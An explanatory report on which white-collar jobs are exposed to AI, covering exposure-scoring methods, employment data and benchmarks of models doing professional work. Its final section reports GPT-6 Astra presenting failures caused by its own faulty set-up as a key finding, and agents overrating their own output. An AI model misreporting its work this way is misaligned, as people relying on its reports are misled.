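# AI and white-collar work: which jobs are exposed, and what protects the others

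## Tasks, jobs and demand: the background

White-collar work, such as drafting contracts, keeping accounts, editing manuscripts, translating manuals and answering customers, is done mainly with words, numbers and records. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used large language models for a growing share of it. Whether a model can do a task is a separate question from whether the person who used to do it loses their job, and much of the argument about AI and employment comes from confusing the two.

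A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it computes a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To train the model, developers run it over an enormous body of books, articles and websites, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions move closer to what people wrote. They then train it further on feedback, rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score well. Current products add software around the model that lets it search files, run code and work through a long assignment in steps. The model learns what makes a good contract or a tactful apology from examples, whereas nearly all earlier office software followed rules that people wrote down.

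### Why economists study tasks

Economists divide jobs into tasks, such as checking a contract clause, because it is hard to tell from a job title what a machine could take over. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) give the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians, manages staff and documents what he finds. Software that reads X-rays does only one of these tasks. A job's *exposure* is the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Researchers score exposure in several competing ways.

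Exposure alone does not show whether a job's wages or employment will rise or fall. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent their days on work that computers would soon take over. Since then, Autor and Thompson report, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% and their numbers have fallen by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% and their numbers have risen by 175%. They argue that accounting software took over the filing and arithmetic, the easy part of the job, and left difficult reconciliations that fewer people could do. Scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing, the hard part, and left counting and stocking that almost anyone could do. They found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, with wages rising and employment shrinking where a job came to require more expertise. They measured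 expertise indirectly, by how specialised the vocabulary in each job's description is.

It also matters whether AI does a task without a person (*automation*) or helps a person who still does it (*augmentation*). A firm automates translation when it publishes machine translations of its help pages without anyone reading them first. A translator who asks a model for several versions of an awkward sentence, and then writes their own, is using the same technology as an aid.

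Tools that augment workers can also lower their wages, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Tasks at work*. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, but the worker's wage can fall if customers do not want many more holes. In their model, technologies that create new tasks for people always raise wages. They estimated the effects of automation and new tasks on 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%.

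### The routine-task theory

The task view took its modern form in an attempt to explain why demand for graduates rose as computers spread. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) took what they called a "machine's-eye" view of work, treating it as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. They called a task *routine* if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Tasks that people find easy could still be nonroutine. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque without much thought, but nobody knew the rules for these tasks well enough to program them.

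Their model fits in one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital and L_N is nonroutine labour. Computers and routine labour are added together inside the bracket, so an employer buys whichever is cheaper, and a falling price of computing lowers the routine wage. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracketed term, so an extra hour of nonroutine work is worth more when there is more routine output. The paper's example is legal research, which improves when the search of the literature is more comprehensive.

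To test this, they combined official descriptions of what each occupation involves with American census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to lose ground in the 1970s, while analytical and interpersonal work gained. The shift was concentrated in the industries computerising fastest, and it hardly appears in the 1960s, before computers had spread. They calculate that it can account for 60% of the estimated move in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in the work done within occupations, which a count of job titles would miss.

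In an interview with Fortune (2026), the economist Nela Richardson made a version of the same argument. She reasoned that automating the routine parts of any job, such as retrieval and scheduling, leaves work that needs judgement and creativity, so there will be more knowledge workers in the end. Her conclusion follows only if software cannot do that work too. This was a reasonable premise in 2003, but even then Autor and colleagues qualified it. They wrote that such tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and mentioned in a footnote that pattern-recognising software was in development.

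### Frey and Osborne's forecast, and their second thoughts

Ten years later two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, dropped the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) argued that with enough data a computer can infer rules that nobody has stated, so it can in principle do almost any task outside a few "engineering bottlenecks". These were perception and manipulation (handling odd objects in cluttered places), creative intelligence, and social intelligence, such as negotiating, persuading and caring. They included creativity because they thought it was hard to state what people value clearly enough to put it into a program, although producing novelty was not particularly difficult for a machine.

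To turn this into numbers, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They described each occupation by nine scores from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They then trained a statistical classifier on the 70 and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations in the data. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of American employment, a figure that was quoted around the world.

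Frey and Osborne's estimate is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Their classifier, trained on half of their hand labels, reproduced the other half well, but this shows only that their judgements were consistent, not that they were correct. They also said they were estimating what was technically possible over "perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. Economists at the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, later rated the tasks within each job instead of the occupation as a whole. According to an article republished by the Center for Jobs, they put 14% of jobs across 32 countries at a similarly high risk. The two studies covered different countries and used different methods, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. More recently, *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (Handel, 2026)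 has argued against the hypothesis of mass job loss.

The detailed list's estimates for office work now look strange. Writers and authors had a 3.8% probability of computerisation, lawyers 3.5%, editors 5.5%, and interpreters and translators 38%. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared the forecasts with American employment between 2019 and 2024. The number of telemarketers (99% probability) fell by 51% and the number of proofreaders (84%) by a third, but the number of technical writers (89%) rose by 9%. Among the occupations they could match, the high-risk group shrank by 3% on average and the moderate-risk group by 6%, the reverse of what the forecasts implied. The period includes a pandemic and only two years of generative AI, so this is only a rough test of the forecasts.

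Frey and Osborne, the two Oxford researchers, had by then revised their own view in a working paper, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, which Fortune (2023) covered that September. They concluded that AI can now potentially do any social task that can be done remotely, while work that depends on meeting people in person is still protected. In creative work, they granted that models recombine existing ideas well, but expected them to produce sequels rather than new narratives. They added copy editors to telemarketers on the list of jobs likely to go. They also put new emphasis on reliability, expecting that because models made things up, firms would use them only where a mistake does little harm, such as a false reference that someone can delete from an essay, and not where it can't be undone, such as a fatal traffic accident.

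In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne doubted that larger models would widen the scope of automation much, but progress since 2023 has gone well past what they expected. Broady and colleagues judge that, with generative AI, creativity is no longer a barrier to automation and social skill is a smaller one. Their examples include tests of emotional intelligence on which several models scored 82% and people averaged 56%, and an announcement by Spotify that most of its developers now review AI-written code instead of writing their own. A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model can calm an angry client, but creativity and social skill, as general categories, no longer mark out safe occupations.

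The reappraisal also warns that counting automatable tasks can mislead. Lamplighters disappeared because electric lighting and central switches made climbing lamp-posts unnecessary, not because a robot learned to climb them. A count of automatable tasks would have classed their jobs as safe. Such a count can also overstate the risk to a job. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American research group EIG, argues that analysts go wrong when they treat a job as a checklist and cross off the exposed tasks, because the remaining tasks may expand or change in character once the others have gone.

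### Written knowledge, unwritten knowledge and judgement

If a machine can learn from examples, the old distinction between what people can and cannot state as rules needs restating. *Codified knowledge* is knowledge that someone has written down as rules, manuals or texts, such as a tax code, a style guide or a glossary of approved terms. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but cannot, or do not, put into words, such as an editor's sense that a chapter starts in the wrong place. Conventional software needed codified knowledge. Autor and Thompson hold that modern AI can readily acquire tacit knowledge as well, though how much of it appears in the examples a model learns from is disputed. Tacit knowledge also includes things an experienced employee could easily write down but nobody has, such as which client reads only the first page or why the firm dropped a supplier.

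The term *load-bearing judgement* helps describe the protection a job may keep when a model has the knowledge. It means a judgement on which the value or safety of the result depends, and whose errors no later step will catch in time. It is a working term, not an established one in economics. For example, a translator's choice of how to render a dose in a patient leaflet is load-bearing if the leaflet goes straight to print. It is no longer load-bearing if a pharmacist compares every figure with the original before printing, although the choice takes the same skill. The term describes a judgement's place in a process more than its difficulty, so a firm can change whether a judgement is load-bearing by adding or removing a check.

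### When cheaper work means more work

Suppose that AI does not replace the writer or translator but halves the time each text takes. Whether there is then less work to go round depends on the buyers. *Demand elasticity*, written e here, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If elasticity stays the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the number of texts bought by 2^e. Each text now needs half the hours. Total hours are therefore multiplied by

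½ × 2^e = 2^(e−1)

When e = 0.5, hours fall to 0.71 times their old level, and when e = 1.5, they rise to 1.41 times. Hours stay the same when e = 1, because the extra orders take up exactly the time saved.

The calculation assumes that the seller passes the whole saving on to the customer. If the time per text halves but the seller cuts the price by only a quarter, buyers have less reason to order more, and hours fall at all three elasticities below.

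| Elasticity (e) | Total hours if the price halves | Total hours if the price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

It also assumes that a person still does some of the work on each text. Once AI does all of it, extra demand does not restore any of the lost working hours.

Frey and Osborne suspected that demand for content is rather inelastic, because readers and viewers have only so many hours in a day. They reasoned that cheaper television would not make people watch much more of it, though it might lead them to watch something better. But many buyers of text are not audiences, so this limit does not apply to them. A manufacturer that could never afford to translate its manuals into Finnish may do so once the price halves. Jobs can also appear in other sectors. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst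 and colleagues (2025) note that customers who save money on one product may spend it in another sector, which helps employment overall but not necessarily the people whose work became cheaper.

Technology can lower pay without reducing employment. Satellite navigation had already made drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable when the ride-hailing company Uber entered a city, and many new drivers joined. Frey and Osborne report that drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10%, while the number of jobs did not fall. They expected language models to have a similar effect in writing and design. Average writers and designers would undercut more skilled competitors, pushing down the wages of many established creators, while novices coming from worse-paid jobs would earn more.

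What happens to an exposed job depends partly on how much of the necessary knowledge a model has learned, whether the tasks can be separated at low cost, who must check the result and answer for it, and whether customers notice a difference in quality. Capable machines have been used longest in writing, editing and translation, so these fields offer the best evidence of which factors have protected workers. It is harder to tell whether the same factors protect lawyers, accountants, programmers and the juniors who hope to join them.

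## How a job's exposure to AI is scored

To score an occupation's exposure to AI, researchers usually take its list of tasks from the O\*NET database, rate how much of each task AI could do, and average the ratings, giving more weight to the more important tasks. Scores differ mostly because researchers rate the tasks differently, and the differences are large enough to put managers near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of another.

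### Halving the time a task takes

Much later work reuses a rubric from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which the journal *Science* published in 2024. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. A task counts as exposed if a language model could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, at the same quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters put each task in one of three classes:

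- E1: a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of a model could.
- E0: neither could.

An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task scores ½ and an E0 task scores 0. Tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" to the occupation get twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. The occupation's score, β, is then

β = Σ w × (E1 + ½E2) / Σ w

where w is 2 for a core task and 1 for a supplemental one, and E1 and E2 are 1 if the task belongs to that class and 0 if not. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound, α, which counts only E1 tasks, and an upper bound, ζ, which counts E2 tasks in full.

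Take an invented occupation, a grants officer at a small charity, with six tasks.

| Task | Weight | Class | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft grant applications | 2 (core) | E1 | 2 |
| Write progress reports for funders | 2 (core) | E1 | 2 |
| Check spending in the accounts against each grant's terms | 2 (core) | E2 | 1 |
| Visit projects and talk to the people running them | 2 (core) | E0 | 0 |
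| Search databases for new funders | 1 (supplemental) | E2 | 0.5 |
| Host donors at events | 1 (supplemental) | E0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.5 and the weights to 10, so β is 0.55. The lower bound is 0.40 and the upper bound is 0.70. They differ only because two of the tasks need extra software. That software was mostly hypothetical in 2023, but chatbots now routinely search files and databases, so the upper bound is probably the better guide to what is possible today.

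The human raters' average β across all occupations was 0.30. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with more than half. Survey researchers had the highest β from human raters, at 0.84. Writers and authors scored about 0.82, as did interpreters and translators. Some scores were odd. Barbers, for example, came out as fairly exposed because the method gives haircuts little more weight than the job's other tasks.

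The raters were the researchers themselves and contractors experienced in judging OpenAI's models, not people who did the jobs being rated. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate the tasks, and its ratings matched the human raters' about two-thirds of the time.

Using an AI model as the rater adds another source of error. In a later experiment, researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same rubric and task descriptions. According to Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, and the models' rankings of occupations barely correlated. A co-author's account, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, instead gives those percentages as the range for the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Either way, the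 highest figure is more than three times the lowest. The co-author adds that conclusions about local employment reversed when the team changed the rating model.

### Scores built on what people use AI for

Companies that run chatbots can look at what people ask for, instead of relying on opinions about what AI could do. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and shared between occupations. It matched each conversation twice, once for what the user wanted and once for what the chatbot did. When a user asks for help with a faulty computer, for example, the user's activity is resolving a computer problem and the chatbot's is advising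 on technology.

An occupation's "AI applicability score" adds up the activities that belong to it:

score = Σ (1 if f ≥ 0.05%, otherwise 0) × c × s × w

For each activity, f is its share of all use, c is the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the task, and s is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight w is the activity's importance to the occupation. The published score averages two versions, one for users' goals and one for the chatbot's actions. The 0.05% cut-off stops a few very popular uses from dominating a ranking drawn from a consumer product. It also makes the absolute numbers fairly arbitrary, so the score is only useful for comparing occupations.

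*Will AI Take Your Job?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that exposure in the July 2025 edition was highest for interpreters and translators, sales representatives, and writers and authors. In the newest edition, the group that includes translators and writers still has the highest score, 0.38. The scores correlate at 0.73 with the Eloundou ratings, which is high for two such different methods. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that the older ratings understated how relevant AI is to proofreaders and software developers.

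These data don't show who was using the chatbot, so a tourist who asks Copilot to translate a menu adds to the evidence on professional translators. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by classifying about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which people use almost entirely for work. Writing was still the most common use, but people also used it for analysis, for decisions and strategy, and for diagnosing faults in programs and systems.

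*Labor market impacts* (March 2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It starts from the Eloundou ratings and keeps only the tasks that appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task counts in full if Claude does it automatically and half if Claude helps a person do it. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Massenkoff and McCrory call this measure *observed exposure*.

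Suppose the grants officer spends 30% of the week drafting applications with Claude's help and 20% on progress reports that Claude writes alone, and the other four tasks hardly appear in the data. Observed exposure is then 0.30 × ½ + 0.20 × 1 = 0.35, compared with a β of 0.55.

For real occupations the gap is often wider. The Eloundou ratings class 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs as exposed to language models, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, while data entry keyers reached 67%. Some 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the gap to weaknesses in the models and to slow adoption, which they blame on legal limits, missing software and the need for people to check results. For example, they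 never saw Claude authorise prescription refills, a task that raters had classed as fully exposed. Part of the gap must also come from people using other companies' products, which a record of Claude's use misses.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked about 9,700 Claude users' survey answers to how they used Claude. The share of their tasks that respondents thought AI could already do alone was above observed exposure but below the theoretical ratings. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Most respondents were enthusiastic enough to use Claude regularly, so they are not a cross-section of workers.

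### An index built on Moravec's paradox

Exposure scores go out of date as models improve, and the AI company Cohere (2026) warns in a review that this matters more once policy analysts reuse old scores in new countries and settings. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tries to avoid this by scoring features of tasks that should not change with each new model. The index starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at things people find hard, such as advanced mathematics, and bad at things people find easy, such as picking up an unfamiliar object. One explanation is that evolution has had far longer to perfect the skills people find easy.

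Schaal had three AI models score some 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each of four features:

- Performance variance (PV): how much people differ in their ability at the task. Wide variation suggests a skill that evolution has not had time to perfect.
- Data abundance (DA): how much material there is for a model to learn from.
- Tacit knowledge (TK): how much of it the task requires.
- Algorithmic gap (AG): whether the brain has a built-in advantage over neural networks, as it does in handling the sense of touch.

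The index averages the four features with equal weight, then averages over tasks, counting core tasks twice:

E = Σ w × ¼(PV + DA + TK + AG) / Σ w

Management, science, technical and engineering jobs scored highest, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs scored lowest. The index has a correlation of 0.72 with the Eloundou ratings.

The index is less useful as evidence on tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge scores tend to fall as the other three rise, so adding all four with equal weight partly cancels them out. The paper's abstract reports that tacit knowledge rises with wages, but the discussion describes it both as the only feature that falls with wages and as something higher-paid workers have more of. One of the three models rated only about 60% of the tasks, and Schaal suspects that a classification error put pharmacy technicians among the five most exposed occupations. The index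 supports the broad claim that desk work is more exposed than manual work, but it can't show whether tacit knowledge protects senior professionals.

### Managers, lawyers, analysts and clerks

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five measures, including those of Eloundou, Microsoft and Anthropic. Because the measures use different scales, the bureau converts each score into a percentile rank and then sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. Another of the five, by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, uses data from 2020 and a different method from the others. The researchers asked online survey workers whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require, such as reading comprehension, rather than whether AI could do particular tasks.

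Translators, writers and clerks who handle records and enquiries score high most consistently across the measures. Information and record clerks score 0.33 on Microsoft's measure, one of its highest scores, and data entry and customer service are near the top of Anthropic's. In the Eloundou study, GPT-4's ratings gave correspondence clerks an exposure score of 95%. The Felten index is an exception and puts clerical work in the middle.

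The methods disagree about managers. The Felten index puts them among the most exposed occupations and Schaal's puts management first, while Microsoft gives top executives 0.11, below cooks. Much of the difference probably comes from what each method treats as a manager's work. Managers need reading, reasoning and planning, all of which AI has improved at, but they spend their days on activities such as supervising staff and settling disputes, which rarely appear in chatbot logs. In Anthropic's survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other work.

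Lawyers rank high on the Felten index, but Microsoft gives lawyers, judges and related workers only 0.17. Legal support workers such as paralegals score 0.06, the same as construction helpers. That seems too low for people who spend their days searching and summarising documents. The most likely reason is that specialised legal activities were too rare in conversations with a free consumer chatbot to pass the 0.05% cut-off. Analysts score high on most measures. Financial analysts are among the most exposed on Anthropic's measure, and logistics and market research analysts are in Schaal's top five, though Microsoft puts financial specialists as a group in the middle, at 0.23.

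### Do the scores predict job losses?

The economist Gad Levanon checked the Felten and Eloundou scores against American employment in 2026. He compared 29 groups of white-collar occupations, using the BLS's survey of about 1.1 million establishments. The survey records occupations from employers' payrolls. An occupation can shrink just because its industry is shrinking, so he measured each occupation's growth relative to the average in the industries where its members work.

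Growth in 2023–25 had a correlation of +0.28 with the Felten index and +0.05 with the Eloundou score. If high exposure meant that AI was replacing people, these correlations should have been negative. With only 29 groups, a correlation would have to reach about 0.37 in either direction to be unusual by chance, so +0.28 does not show that exposed jobs did better. But the two figures make a strong negative relationship unlikely.

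The table lists Microsoft's scores beside the growth rates for the nine groups where Levanon gives figures for both periods. Levanon did not test the scores.

| Occupation group | Microsoft score | Growth 2015–19 (% a year) | Growth 2023–25 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and record clerks | 0.33 | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Office supervisors | 0.25 | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.24 | −2.5 | +0.9 |
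| Business operations specialists | 0.24 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| Engineers | 0.22 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Art and design workers | 0.20 | +2.8 | −2.7 |
| Life scientists | 0.20 | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| Lawyers | 0.17 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Operations specialties managers | 0.14 | +4.7 | +5.5 |

The group with the highest score shrank fastest and the group with the lowest grew fastest, but the middle of the table is much less orderly. Art and design workers and life scientists have the same score, yet one group grew while the other shrank. Levanon also chose these rows because they were informative, so they are a reason to test the use-based scores properly but don't count as a test.

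Levanon sees two possible explanations for his result. The first is that exposure may measure only whether AI can be applied to a job's work, so a worker AI helps and a worker AI replaces would get the same high score. Eloundou and colleagues say that their measure does not separate the two. The second is that the ranking may be wrong, because raters treat judgement as one more activity that AI can assist. Levanon argues that what matters is how completely a job's output can be specified and checked without a person's judgement, which he calls codifiability. This would explain why translators, who are skilled, lost ground while managers did not.

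Levanon's argument fits the data partly because he made it after seeing them. He concedes that he explained the secretaries after the fact, by arguing that earlier computerisation had already removed their routine work. But he has also made testable predictions. He expects the numbers of claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists, which are still growing or roughly flat, to start falling within two to three years.

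His data also leave out freelancers, cover about 46% of employment, and contain little from 2025 and nothing from 2026. They are not enough to link the break to the arrival of generative AI, because white-collar hiring slowed generally in the same years. A reader commenting on his post adds that many firms had overhired customer service and office staff during the pandemic and would have cut back anyway.

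Other tests of exposure scores have had mixed results. Anthropic compared observed exposure with official projections for 2024 to 2034 and found that projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure, while the Eloundou ratings alone showed no relationship. Agreement with a forecast is weaker evidence than agreement with what happened. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) used unemployment records from American states, but its data stop in 2020, before the current generation of models. In Israel, the Taub Center found that more exposed people were more likely to be unemployed or to have given up looking for work. In the United States, Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* cites a tracker in which unemployment claims rose among some highly exposed groups, and a Yale study that found no effect on employment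 or wages.

### Adding up tasks, and deciding what a task is

All of these scores treat an occupation as a bundle of independent parts, a flaw that better ratings would not fix. The BLS notes this about all five of the measures it combines. The grants officer's β is 0.55 whether or not the applications depend on the project visits. They probably do, because a model can write a fluent application from thin notes, but somebody has to find out what the project achieved. If so, faster drafting may make the visits more valuable, and a simple average would not reflect this. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks must come before others and that a task list may leave out unstated skills the job requires. They write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if tasks turn out to be a poor description of how people work.

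The scores also depend on how a job is divided into tasks. If the grants officer's entry had listed "write applications and progress reports" as one core task instead of two, the weights would add up to 8 and the points to 3.5, and β would be 0.44 instead of 0.55 for the same job.

Even trained raters struggle to tell activities apart. When Tomlinson and colleagues independently labelled the same conversations, their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute this to unclear boundaries between activities. A broad label can also cover very different work. O\*NET gives both casino cage workers and online merchants the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions", but cage workers cash cheques for customers in person, while online merchants can do all their transactions on a computer.

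Employers also affect which tasks count as exposed, because they can reorganise the work. If the charity replaces its visits with recorded video calls, or asks projects to fill in a monthly form, a task that no model could speed up becomes a transcript or table that a model can summarise. The rating changes even if the model is the same. A firm can also make a task less exposed by requiring a named person to approve each application before it goes out. Levanon points out that this kind of accountability belongs to a position and not to any one task, so it appears on no task list and the scores do not count it.

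## What AI systems achieve on complete pieces of professional work

Instead of relying on ratings, researchers can also give a model a whole assignment and ask people who know the work whether the result is good enough. They call a fixed set of such assignments a *benchmark*. Since October 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from professional work, and the best scores range from 12% to about 80%. Much of that variation comes from which work the testers chose, how much they explained to the model and how strictly they marked.

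### Work done to a written brief

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on the kind of work they do. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a professional's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one. For 220 of the tasks, other people from the same occupation compared unlabelled deliverables from the models and the professional, spending over an hour on each comparison. A model passes a task when the grader ranks its work at least as good as the professional's.

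Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. All the models tested now have successors. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), so the benchmark cannot be used to rank today's leading models.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a far lower figure in the same month. The researchers, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 finished projects, most from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects had taken people 28.9 hours on average and cost a median of $200. Three evaluators decide by majority whether each AI deliverable meets the brief as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the best score was 15.8%, by Anthropic's Claude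 Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Both groups first tested models of the same generation, so the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% comes from differences between the tests. The freelance projects are longer, and many call for 3D models, animation or architectural drawings, which agents must produce with specialist software. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* attributes 45.6% of the early failures to amateurish quality and 35.7% to incomplete work, with some projects failing on both counts. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, so the overall rate probably understates what a model could do for an office that mainly produces text. The evaluators of the freelance projects also knew which deliverable was the professional's, which may have made them harsher. OpenAI's graders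 were supposed not to know, although output from Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes included its name.

A model can save time well before it passes half its tests. Suppose an expert needs H hours for a task and R hours to review a model's attempt, and the attempt is good enough with probability p. If the expert tries the model once and does the work by hand when it fails, the expected time is

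R + (1 − p) × H

Suppose an expert spends an hour reviewing a model's attempt at a seven-hour task, and does the task from scratch if the attempt fails. Trying the model first saves time on average if its success rate is higher than the review time divided by the task time, which here is one in seven. At a success rate of 47.6%, the expected time falls from 7 hours to about 4.7. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed scenarios of this sort and found potential savings in both time and money. The calculation holds only if the expert can tell a good deliverable from a bad one within the hour.

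AI systems score lower on two newer benchmarks than on GDPval. The best model scored 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which has professional tasks from eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), from a Berkeley research centre, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, and The College Fix reported that every agent tested scored 0% on its hardest tier. These figures are poor guides to ordinary office work. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most powerful models to earn the most money, and left out government, property and insurance. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that people often design benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, which requires tasks that current models still fail.

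### Work in which nobody names the problem

Professionals often receive requests that describe the wrong problem. A manager may ask for a performance improvement plan (a formal warning with targets) for an employee whose files show that they are a protected whistleblower. A competent human resources officer would stop work on the plan after finding this, however clearly the manager had listed the employee's shortcomings.

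*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), published in April, contains 223 tasks, most of them based on real incidents in fields such as acquisitions, contract negotiation and clinical pharmacy. People with experience of such situations checked the scenarios and the expected reasoning. In one task, a buyer offers to acquire a company, gives it 48 hours to answer and demands 60 days of exclusivity. Models tend to estimate the company's value from its expected cash flows and compare that with the offer. The expert's answer starts with the deadline and the exclusivity demand, because a buyer who wants to prevent rival bids probably thinks its offer is low.

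Maloo gives each task mandatory criteria, written to catch the mistakes he expected, and a model that misses any of them scores zero on that task. The files contain every fact the model needs, and it can run code, so neither missing data nor bad arithmetic explains a failure. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models, met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks. The top eight models averaged 17.8%.

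When Maloo asked them directly, the models could explain why a costly signal is more credible than a cheap one, yet in a salary negotiation they accepted a candidate's claim of a rival offer without question. Different models failed on different tasks. Sending each task to whichever of the top eight could solve it would have covered 50.7% of the benchmark, nearly twice the best single score. But a manager with eight confidently written memos could pick the right one only by recognising the problem.

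Maloo chose situations in which the obvious reading is wrong, so the failure rate on ordinary work should be lower than 72%. Some of his expected answers are also debatable. For example, a 48-hour deadline might only mean that the buyer is choosing between two companies. But many of the errors are basic, and Maloo describes them as the kind a senior practitioner would correct in a junior's first draft.

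The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October test gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the job is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easier criteria. They add that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

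Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

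### What the failures have in common

In all of these tests, models often completed the assignment without checking whether the result served its purpose. KWBench was designed to test for this, but it also happened in Epoch's ordinary research work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas a human researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

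Models also tend to stop at their first attempt. Hong saw this in the November research tasks, where models also reused existing ideas. In GDPval, GPT-5 often delivered PDFs with black squares in place of characters, a fault visible to anyone who opened the file. Patwardhan and colleagues then added general instructions to check the work, including by looking at an image of each page. The share of agents that inspected their deliverables this way rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and graders preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. The model could already check its work but rarely did so unprompted. The Center for AI Safety now pairs each agent with a second one that acts as a demanding client and sends the work back, because agents rate their own output too highly.

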